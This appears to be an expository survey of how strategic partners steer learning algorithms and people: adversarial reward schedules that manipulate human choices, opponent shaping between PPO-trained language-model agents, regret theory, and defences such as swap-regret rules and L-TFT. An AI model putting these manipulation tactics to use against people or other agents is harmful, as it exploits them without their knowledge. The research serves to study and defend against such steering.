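The adversary relied on participants never seeing the reward they would have received for the other square. Against Q-learners, it gave the target a few early rewards and the other square none, which kept the chance of choosing the target at around 70 to 80%. Later it used up the other square's 25 rewards when the learner would probably choose the target and miss them, because a missed reward doesn't change a Q-learner's values.

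The adversary needed a different strategy for people. It began by rewarding the target repeatedly, then rewarded it only now and then to save rewards for later. If a person chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some people tended to go back to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, and the adversary learned to place a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

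An adversary trained for one kind of learner did poorly against the other. The one trained on people got simulated Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the one trained on Q-learners got the network that imitated people to choose it 58.1% of the time. The similar results of 73.4% and 70% therefore show that the same method of attack can work on both kinds of learner, not that people learn like Q-learners.

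Steering a Q-learner may not require knowing its update rule. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary on behaviour from 1,000 simulated learners, without giving it any information about the rule. They report that it did about as well as an earlier method designed with the rule in mind.

In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only reorder the symbols, and it didn't see how anyone responded. It still raised the average number of errors in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7, mainly by placing more of the rare symbols near the end.

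### A trust game

The third experiment was an actual repeated game, in which people played an investor and the adversary played a trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor received 20 units and could send some to the trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. Unlike in the task with two squares, the adversary could influence people only through its own moves.

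Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. The selfish adversary repaid generously at first, especially when people had invested little, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the fair adversary or a trustee that repaid at random.

The fair adversary also used early generosity to encourage larger investments, because a small investment makes equal earnings impossible. If the investor sends 4 units, it keeps 16, and the trustee has only 12 even if it returns nothing. An investment of 10 becomes 30, and returning a third of that leaves each player with 20. The fair adversary produced a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either of the other trustees.

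This is good evidence that a player can learn to steer people using only its moves in a game. Repaying at random is a weak benchmark, though. The experiment didn't compare the selfish adversary with a simple fixed rule, such as repaying half until the last round, so it doesn't show how much the adversary gained by tracking each person's behaviour.

### What changes in people's choices

In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues re-examined steering in the two-square task and the key-pressing task. They described people's behaviour with a much smaller neural network, with four internal units, and looked for its fixed points. A fixed point is the preference at which the network would settle if the same event kept happening, such as a person choosing one square without reward.

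For one square, the no-reward fixed point moved from −0.24 without the adversary to +1.11 with it. On a log-odds scale, that is a change from a slight preference against an action to a preference of about three to one for it. George and colleagues report in a second abstract that the fixed points for rewarded choices didn't change significantly. Under the adversary, going without a reward no longer turned people away from that choice. This fits the tactic of rewarding the target only occasionally, which gets people used to choosing it without a reward each time.

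The fixed points come from a model of people's choices, so they are indirect evidence about the people. A small network fitted to an unusual sequence of rewards might also have different fixed points because it has to describe different situations. George and colleagues found that people's initial fixed points predicted how susceptible they were, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% of people they classed as resistant had started out almost indifferent between the options. George and colleagues propose using shifts in the fixed points to detect manipulation.

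### People steering learning algorithms

People can also do the steering. In a large internet experiment, Duersch, Kolb and colleagues, in *Rage against the machines* (2010), had people play a market game against computers without telling them which learning rule the computer followed. In this game, a Cournot duopoly, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. The five rules were:

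- best response to the opponent's last move
- fictitious play, which best responds to the average of the opponent's past moves
- reinforcement learning, the closest of the five to Q-learning
- trial and error
- imitation, which copies the more successful player

People often gave up some short-term profit to influence the computer's later moves, which Duersch and colleagues call strategic teaching. People could exploit every rule except imitation.

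A hypothetical example shows why imitation can be an exception. Suppose two firms produce at no cost and the price is 12 minus their total output. In equilibrium, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. If a person running one firm always produces 6, a best-responding computer running the other will produce 3, so the person earns 18 and the computer earns 9. An imitator instead copies the firm that earned more, so it also produces 6. Total output then reaches 12, the price falls to zero and neither firm earns anything. Committing to a high output is therefore unprofitable against an imitator, even though its rule isn't designed to punish.

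People in this experiment don't need to know the computer's values or settings, and the reinforcement learner keeps adapting while they play. It is therefore closer to a naive Q-learner than Rocher and colleagues' frozen pricing algorithms are. But people had to discover a good strategy for themselves, so their profits don't measure the most a planner could gain.

### Language models that learn between games

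*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tested whether one language model can steer another through its moves alone. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, a small open model. Each saw a description of the game and the previous round's moves, and answered with a single letter.

The opponent learned by PPO, the policy-gradient method that Khan and colleagues' opponents also used. After each episode of 20 rounds, PPO adjusted a small set of added weights in the model. The steering player, or shaper, updated its weights only after five episodes, an arrangement like M-FOS's outer game. The shaper also had a running count of how often each pair of moves had occurred.

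In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player gets 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. In chicken, each player gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if both go straight. If only one goes straight, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. In the stag hunt, an assurance game, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts hare, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

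| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

These are average payoffs per round in 100 games played after training. In chicken and the stag hunt, Bully would get about the same payoffs against a learner that best responds, and the shaper did soon learn to go straight in chicken.

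In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. The opponent ended up earning far less than the 1 per round it could have guaranteed itself by defecting. If the opponent had averaged at least 1, the shaper could have earned no more than 3.67.

A stateless Q-learner would probably escape from this trap, because its value for cooperating would fall below its value for defecting. PPO instead compares each result with a learned estimate of the payoff. For an opponent that almost always cooperates, that estimate approaches 0, so receiving 0 barely changes its policy, and it hardly ever tries defecting. The study didn't test this explanation, which is inferred from how the two methods work.

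The researchers checked whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They gave one of two ordinary learners a similar count of past moves, and in the prisoner's dilemma both still ended up defecting. In chicken, the better-informed learner got its preferred outcome in 80% of runs, but it lost every time when the researchers changed the letters that stood for its opponent's actions, which altered the opponent's initial habits. A shaper still won against the same opponent.

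Shaping also helped the opponent when the shaper had a reason to cooperate. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper received 6 for mutual cooperation and the opponent's payoffs were unchanged. The shaper averaged 5.88 and the opponent 2.86, compared with 1 each for two ordinary learners.

All these results come from one small model in two-action games where the players couldn't talk to each other. They mainly concern agents whose developers retrain them on data from their interactions. A language model can also change its behaviour within a conversation by reading what has happened so far, but the opponent saw only the last round, so the results provide little evidence about steering through that kind of learning.

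### How much the attacker controlled

The tests gave attackers different kinds of influence.

| Test | Target | Was the target learning during the attack? | What the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocher and colleagues, main attacks | Q-learning pricers | No | Its own prices |
| Dezfouli and colleagues, two squares | Simulated Q-learners and people | Yes | The reward for each action, with a fixed total |
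| Dezfouli and colleagues, trust game | People | Yes | Its own repayments |
| Duersch and colleagues | Five learning rules | Yes | Its own output |
| *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* | Language models trained by PPO | Yes, between episodes | Its own moves |

Only the two-square task directly tests an attacker against Q-learners that are still learning. The attacker in that task assigns rewards instead of playing a game, so it can reward the target square and not the other in the same round. A partner in the prisoner's dilemma can't reward cooperation without also offering a larger reward for defecting, so steering a Q-learner towards cooperation is harder than steering it towards a square.

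The two-square task is harder in another respect, because the adversary must assign 25 rewards to the action it wants to discourage, while a partner in a game has no such quota.

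## Judging and reducing a learning rule's exposure

Before a company lets a learning rule set its prices or place its bids, it can test how easily a partner could steer the rule. The test requires a payoff table for the game, a simulated copy of the learner and several kinds of partner.

### A test procedure

1. **Compute the benchmarks.** These are the learner's security level and the partner's Stackelberg value. The tester also runs the rule against a second copy of itself, to see what both players earn when nobody is steering.
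2. **Run the rule against three partners.** One commits to a single action, as Bully does. Another rewards and punishes, as Godfather does. The last one plans over the learner's action values.
3. **Vary the settings.** These include the learning rate, exploration rate and starting values, and whether the partner starts steering before or after exploration ends. The tester should also add a constant to every payoff while leaving the starting values alone, since the result can depend on where zero lies.
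4. **Record the partner's gain and the learner's loss separately.** Steering can help both players, so neither number can be read off the other.

Littman and Stone's results for Bully against a stateless Q-learner show why the numbers have to be separate.

| Game | Partner's gain over a second learner | Learner's gain over the same baseline | Partner's payoff minus Stackelberg value | Learner's payoff minus security level |
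|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | +1.42 | +1.52 | −0.15 | +1.95 |
| Chicken | +0.92 | −0.98 | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | +0.02 | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.05 |

In the assurance game, the learner gains even more than the partner, but a tester who looked only at the partner's gain would rank that game as the worst case. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner earns more than its Stackelberg value only because the learner explores, so the tester should subtract the effect of exploration before attributing the partner's gain to steering.

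Comparing the learner's earnings with its security level can also fail to reveal a serious loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, the alternating plan leaves the learner well above its security level but with only half of what it could have earned against the same moves. The tester should therefore also compute the learner's regret, which is the gap between what it earned and what its best single action would have earned against the same moves.

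Regret is simple to calculate from a payoff table, but an outside auditor may have only the learner's records, which don't include the payoffs of unplayed actions. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that an auditor can still estimate regret if the learner explores enough and the auditor knows the learner's probability of choosing each action.

Arslantas and colleagues intend their fully informed planner as a benchmark for partners that know less. In a small game, this planner gives a good estimate of the worst case. In large games, finding a nearly optimal plan can be computationally hard, as Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved for mean-based learners, so failing to find a profitable plan doesn't prove that the learning rule is safe.

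### What a no-regret guarantee allows

A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a steering player can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any such learner if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (never better than some alternative). The steering player commits to a mixed action that makes the response it wants strictly the best one. Every other response then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose one only in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero as T grows.

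Whether the steering player can get more depends on the kind of no-regret learner. In some games, it can do so against learners that use mean-based rules such as Hedge. Over T rounds, a mean-based learner plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total payoff so far trails another's by more than γT, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. The totals include what each action would have earned in rounds when the learner played something else.

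Deng and colleagues use a game with three learner actions to show how a partner can exploit this. In the version below, one small payoff is set to 0.1. The steering player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The steering player wants to play bottom while the learner plays right. But if the steering player commits to bottom with a probability above one half, the learner's best response is middle. At exactly one half, right is a best response, but the steering player averages 0, which is its Stackelberg value.

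Suppose the game lasts 2,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total, which is nearly what a mean-based learner does. The steering player plays top for the first 1,000 rounds and bottom for the rest.

| Rounds | Steering player | Learner | Steering player's payoff per round | Totals at the end: left, middle, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | Top | Left | 0 | 100, −1,000, 0 |
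| 1,001 to 1,100 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −900, 0 |
| 1,101 to 2,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | −900, 0, 0 |

The steering player averages 0.9 per round, and this average approaches 1 as the payoff of 0.1 shrinks. In each of the last 900 rounds, middle would have given the learner a payoff of 1, but middle's total is still making up for the first half of the game.

The learner has no regret, because it earned 0 in total and its best single action would also have earned 0. *Mean-based algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) likewise shows that the exploited learner in Deng and colleagues' original example has regret that grows more slowly than T. A learner with low regret can therefore still be exploited.

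### Swap regret

Swap regret catches this kind of exploitation. Instead of comparing the learner with one action for the whole game, it asks how much the learner could have gained by replacing each of its actions with another wherever it occurred. If the learner played bₜ in round t, its swap regret is the maximum, over all replacement rules φ, of

Σ [payoff of φ(bₜ) − payoff of bₜ].

In the example, the learner would have earned 900 more by playing middle every time it played right, so its total swap regret is 900, or 0.45 per round. A learner has no swap regret if the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

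Deng and colleagues proved that a partner can't average much more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret. The Stackelberg value is the most the partner can get from any mixture of its actions to which the learner best responds. How often the partner plays each action in the rounds where the learner plays right gives one such mixture. Because the learner has no swap regret, right must be very nearly a best response to it, so the partner's average over those rounds can't be much above its Stackelberg value. The same is true of the rounds in which the learner plays left or middle.

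A no-regret learner with only two actions also has no swap regret, so the same limit applies in chicken, assurance and the prisoner's dilemma. Deng and colleagues also proved that a no-regret learner's partner can get no more than the Stackelberg value in constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always have the same sum.

Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, call a rule non-manipulable if a partner can never do better in the long run by changing its behaviour over time than by committing to one mixed action. With a single learner, a no-regret rule is non-manipulable exactly when it has no swap regret. A designer who wants a no-regret rule to be non-manipulable in every game therefore needs one with no swap regret.

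### Where a Q-learner stands

A Q-learner with a constant learning rate and a constant exploration rate is neither mean-based nor no-regret. Constant exploration alone rules out both, because the learner keeps playing inferior actions in a fixed share of rounds. *Using Non-Stationary Bandits for Learning in Repeated Cournot Games with Non-Stationary Demand* (2022) gives only a linear bound on this learner's regret, which allows total regret to grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

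By the two-action theorem, a no-regret learner in the prisoner's dilemma would limit its partner to a long-run average payoff of 1, but the alternating plan earns 4 against a Q-learner that doesn't explore.

Deng and colleagues' game shows that exploration doesn't remove the weakness. In an illustrative calculation, the stateless learner has learning and exploration rates of 0.1. It values right at 0, middle slightly below 0 and left close to −1. The steering player normally plays bottom. Whenever the learner tries middle against bottom, the steering player switches to top until the learner plays middle again.

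The learner receives 1 when it tries middle against bottom, which raises middle's value to about 0.05 and makes it the preferred action. The learner then plays middle against top and receives −1, so middle's value falls back to about −0.05 and the learner returns to playing right. This cycle can repeat forever. The steering player averages about 1.67 and the learner about −0.03. The learner would have averaged about 0.93 if it had always played middle against the same moves.

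The steering player can do this without knowing any action values, by cancelling each good experience of middle with a bad one. This works because the Q-learner gives both experiences equal weight, even though it tries middle in only one round in 30 when it prefers right.

Learning rules with proven guarantees correct for this by dividing each payoff by the probability of the action that earned it. The rare payoff of 1 would then count as 30, and the later −1 as only about −1.07, because by then the learner was very likely to choose the action that earned it. Durmann and Kleber proved that a version of ε-greedy is mean-based if it makes this correction, adds up all past payoffs and reduces its exploration slowly. At the rate they suggest, the learner still explores in about 17% of rounds after 10,000 rounds and 6% after a million. Making a Q-learner mean-based would also expose it to the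 attack on mean-based learners, so it isn't a remedy for steering.

If the learner can work out the payoffs its unplayed actions would have earned, a simpler change is to update every action's value in every round. This defeats this particular plan because middle's value then rises whenever the steering player plays bottom, but other plans might still work.

A Q-learner can still do well in ordinary tests. Zawadzki and colleagues found that Q-learning had the lowest average regret of the 11 algorithms they tested, at 0.008, and no regret in 89.5% of its runs. But the opponents weren't planning against it, so these results are weak evidence of how it would do against a partner that knows how it adjusts.

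### The cost of eliminating swap regret

Hartline describes a standard way to build a rule with no swap regret from ordinary no-regret rules. The learner runs one copy of the ordinary rule for each of its actions. In every round:

1. Each copy recommends a probability for every action.
2. The learner finds a set of probabilities that stays the same whether it uses them to pick an action directly or to pick a copy whose recommendation it then follows.
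3. It plays an action drawn from those probabilities.
4. It passes the round's payoffs to every copy, scaled by the probability of that copy's action.

The copy for right therefore learns mainly from periods when the learner plays right. In Deng and colleagues' game, it would soon learn that middle yields a higher payoff in those periods, whatever happened in the first half of the game.

Low swap regret takes longer to guarantee than low ordinary regret. For a learner with three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bounds in Hartline's review guarantee ordinary regret of at most 0.01 per round after about 44,000 rounds, and swap regret that low after about 132,000. Both figures assume that the learner sees the payoff every action would have earned. If it sees only the payoffs it receives, the guarantee for ordinary regret takes about 228,000 rounds. Learners often do better than these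 bounds, but a designer can't rely on that.

The partner can gain a lot even when the learner's remaining regret is small. In another of Hartline's examples, the partner always plays up and earns 1 if the learner plays left and 0 if it plays right. The learner earns 0 from left and, say, 0.01 from right. If it plays left half the time, it loses 0.005 per round, while its partner gains 0.5.

Having no swap regret also has strategic drawbacks. A learner with this property must stop cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma except in a vanishing share of rounds, because defecting always has a higher payoff against the same moves. Two such learners end up with a payoff of 1 each, and Godfather can't get one to cooperate. The rule doesn't protect the learner from an opponent's commitment either. In chicken, Bully can still push it into the equilibrium where its payoff is 1.5.

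A learner with no swap regret may make its partner's task easier. In some games, a partner needs exponentially many rounds to find its Stackelberg strategy against a mean-based learner. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that the partner can find the strategy efficiently in the same games if the learner has no swap regret. The partner has to play each action for only a moderate time to learn what it needs from the learner's response.

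The guarantee also covers only one learner. Collina and colleagues give the example of a marketplace owner facing many sellers, each with its own pricing algorithm. They prove that the owner may be able to manipulate the sellers jointly even if every algorithm has no swap regret. They construct algorithms that prevent this without shared randomness, but these require the sellers to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They prove that no fast method can provide this protection in all games unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

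### Does noise protect a learner?

Learners often work from imprecise payoffs, such as an advertising platform's estimates of how many people will click. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) examined mathematically whether this imprecision makes learners harder to exploit in zero-sum games. Their learner uses a rule from the follow-the-regularised-leader family, which includes Hedge. These rules favour actions with high total payoffs but add a penalty that discourages extreme probabilities.

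The surplus is the partner's total payoff minus what it could guarantee itself by playing the game's equilibrium strategy. In a zero-sum game, the surplus per round against a no-regret learner must shrink towards zero, but the total can keep growing. Earlier work found that, without noise and with a suitable constant learning rate, the total grows like √T, where T is the number of rounds.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis compare three ways to earn a surplus when random errors affect the learner's totals and its learning rate ηₜ falls over time:

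- **Repeating one strategy** earns only a bounded total, however long the game lasts.
- **Leaning towards a better response** uses knowledge of where the noisy learner settles on average. If that average behaviour is exploitable, small deviations from the equilibrium strategy earn a total that grows at least like 1/η_T, where η_T is the learning rate at the end.
- **Alternating** between two strategies that average out to the equilibrium strategy moves the learner one way and profits from its reaction. The total grows at least like the sum of the learning rates.

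Each result holds only under certain conditions on the game and the noise. With a learning rate that falls as 1/√t, the second method recovers the √T growth of the noiseless case for common kinds of noise. Noise therefore doesn't reliably protect the learner, but it changes which method works. If errors build up over time and the learning rate falls slowly, the noise can push the learner to play a single action almost always, which weakens alternation.

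These theorems don't apply to a Q-learner, whose estimates give less weight to older payoffs and update one action at a time. Its update rule suggests that noise could still help it. If the learner sees random payoff errors that the planner doesn't, the planner's copy of its action values becomes inexact. With a learning rate of 0.1, errors with a standard deviation of 1 make each value vary by about 0.23. In the prisoner's dilemma, that would disrupt a plan that keeps the value of cooperating only just above the value of defecting. Strict alternation leaves a margin of at least 0.42, so it would fail less often.

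### Guaranteeing a minimum payoff

Powers and Shoham proposed three criteria for judging a learning algorithm. They allow each one a small error and a limited time to take effect:

- **Targeted optimality:** against a chosen class of opponents, the algorithm earns nearly as much as the best response would.
- **Compatibility:** against a copy of itself, it earns nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
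- **Safety:** against any opponent, it earns nearly its security level.

A naive Q-learner that explores enough can come close to meeting the first criterion against partners that never change. It fails compatibility in the assurance game, where two stateless learners averaged 1.43 although mutual cooperation gives each 3. It also fails safety in matching pennies, where a planner can hold it below its security level of 0.

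Powers and Shoham's algorithm meets the safety criterion by switching to the strategy that guarantees its security level when its average payoff falls too low. This requires access to the payoff table.

M-Qubed (short for "max or minimax Q-learning"), which Jacob Crandall and Michael Goodrich introduced in 2005, builds a similar safeguard into Q-learning. The learner remembers recent moves by both players and starts with the highest values the game allows. It plays the highest-valued action while that value exceeds the security level, and otherwise plays its security strategy. It also plays the security strategy more often as its losses build up. Crandall and Goodrich proved that its average payoff doesn't end up below the security level, and found that two copies learned to cooperate or compromise in a wide range of games.

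The memory and high starting values help M-Qubed reach cooperation, but they slow its learning. M-Qubed also needs its own payoff table to compute the security strategy.

Guaranteeing the learner a minimum payoff doesn't limit how much its partner can earn. In the calculation with Deng and colleagues' game, the Q-learner's average payoff of −0.03 almost equals its security level of 0, yet its partner earns 1.67 more than the partner's own Stackelberg value. A designer who cares how the learner does relative to a competitor therefore needs more than this guarantee.

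### Punishing exploitative learning

In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché take a different approach with learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT). An L-TFT agent responds to how its partner appears to be learning, rather than to single moves as ordinary tit-for-tat does. It cooperates with a partner that seems to be learning to raise the players' total payoff, and punishes one that doesn't.

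The L-TFT agent trains one strategy on the sum of both players' rewards and another, for punishment, on the negative of its partner's reward. It also fits two models to the partner's moves. One assumes that the partner is a cooperative learner that explores at an unknown temperature, and the other allows almost any behaviour. If the flexible model fits clearly better, the agent punishes for one episode of 20 rounds and announces that it is doing so. An L-TFT agent doesn't retaliate when punished, so one punishment doesn't lead to a series of them.

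Clifton and Riché tested L-TFT with learners based on a deep version of Q-learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, two L-TFT agents learned to cooperate. They also built an exploiter that simulates the agent's test and defects whenever it expects to escape detection. The table gives average payoffs over 4,000 rounds when the exploiter assumes it faces the most lenient test. The L-TFT agent's payoff is listed first.

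| L-TFT agent's test | Against a lenient L-TFT agent | Against the exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | −0.98, −1.38 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| Intermediate | −1.09, −1.13 | −1.21, −1.35 |
| Lenient | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

A strict test lowers an exploiter's payoff, but it also leads the agent to punish partners that are cooperating. Two strict agents averaged payoffs of only −1.28 and −1.20. A lenient test avoids most false alarms but lets the exploiter gain more. Over longer runs, every pairing of an L-TFT agent with an exploiter or another L-TFT agent settled into mutual cooperation, so the exploiter's advantage was temporary.

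L-TFT punishes a naive selfish learner effectively but earns little while doing so. If a designer expects mostly naive partners, an agent using L-TFT would give up reward to enforce a standard that those partners don't take into account. L-TFT also assumes that each agent knows the other's rewards and that the owners have agreed on what counts as a good joint outcome. Clifton and Riché call the assumption about rewards perhaps their most restrictive, because an owner could gain by misrepresenting them.

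### When owners choose the learning rules

If a partner can steer a learner, choosing a learning rule becomes a strategic move. Clifton and Riché call this a learning game, in which each owner picks a learning algorithm and receives the payoff it earns. In a learning equilibrium, no owner can gain by being the only one to switch algorithms. A rule that looks good in isolation may not be part of a learning equilibrium, because another owner may do better by switching to an algorithm that exploits it.

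Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, show that an owner can gain by giving its agent false payoffs, without changing the algorithm. They study no-regret agents in markets where two firms choose how much to produce. In their example, the price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both owners report this cost truthfully, each agent learns to produce 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36.

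Suppose one owner gives its agent a falsely low unit cost of 3/8. The agent produces more, so the other firm's agent learns to produce less. The first firm's true profit rises to 1/32, while the other firm's falls to 1/64. The owner has used its agent to commit to higher output, though the agent itself isn't trying to influence anyone.

When both owners do this, each reports a cost of 2/5 in equilibrium. The table gives the true profit of the firm whose owner chooses the row.

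| | Other owner reports 1/2 | Other owner reports 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Report 1/2, the true cost | 0.0278 | 0.0178 |
| Report 2/5 | 0.0311 | 0.0200 |

Reporting 2/5 gives an owner a higher payoff whatever the other owner does, but when both report it, each gets less than if both had told the truth. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though their agents learn exactly as designed.

Misreporting can make both owners better off. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, one player has an action that is always better, and its agent learns to play it when the owner reports truthfully. By misreporting, the owner can make the agent play the other action most of the time, which changes what the second agent learns. After both owners adjust their reports, the first owner's payoff rises from 2 to nearly 3, and the second owner also earns more than under truthful reports. Kolumbus and Nisan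 prove that a player with such a dominant action has an incentive to misreport whenever its Stackelberg outcome differs from the truthful equilibrium, as long as it can choose from a wide enough range of reports.

Learning late can also work as a commitment. In chicken, an owner can make its agent defect for the first few thousand rounds before it starts to learn. By then, an opposing naive Q-learner will usually have begun to yield, so the late learner can adapt freely because defecting is already its best response. If both owners delay, however, their agents clash as two Bullies would, and both owners lose until one agent starts to learn. Each owner still has a reason to prolong this contest, which Littman and Stone describe as one over who learns last.

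Completely uncoupled learning rules, such as stateless Q-learning, use only a player's own past actions and payoffs. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) proves that no such rule can both lead its users to the highest total payoff in every game of a broad class and ensure that no player ever gains by switching to another uncoupled rule. The proof uses a player who keeps the common rule but feeds it altered payoffs, the same manipulation that Kolumbus and Nisan describe.
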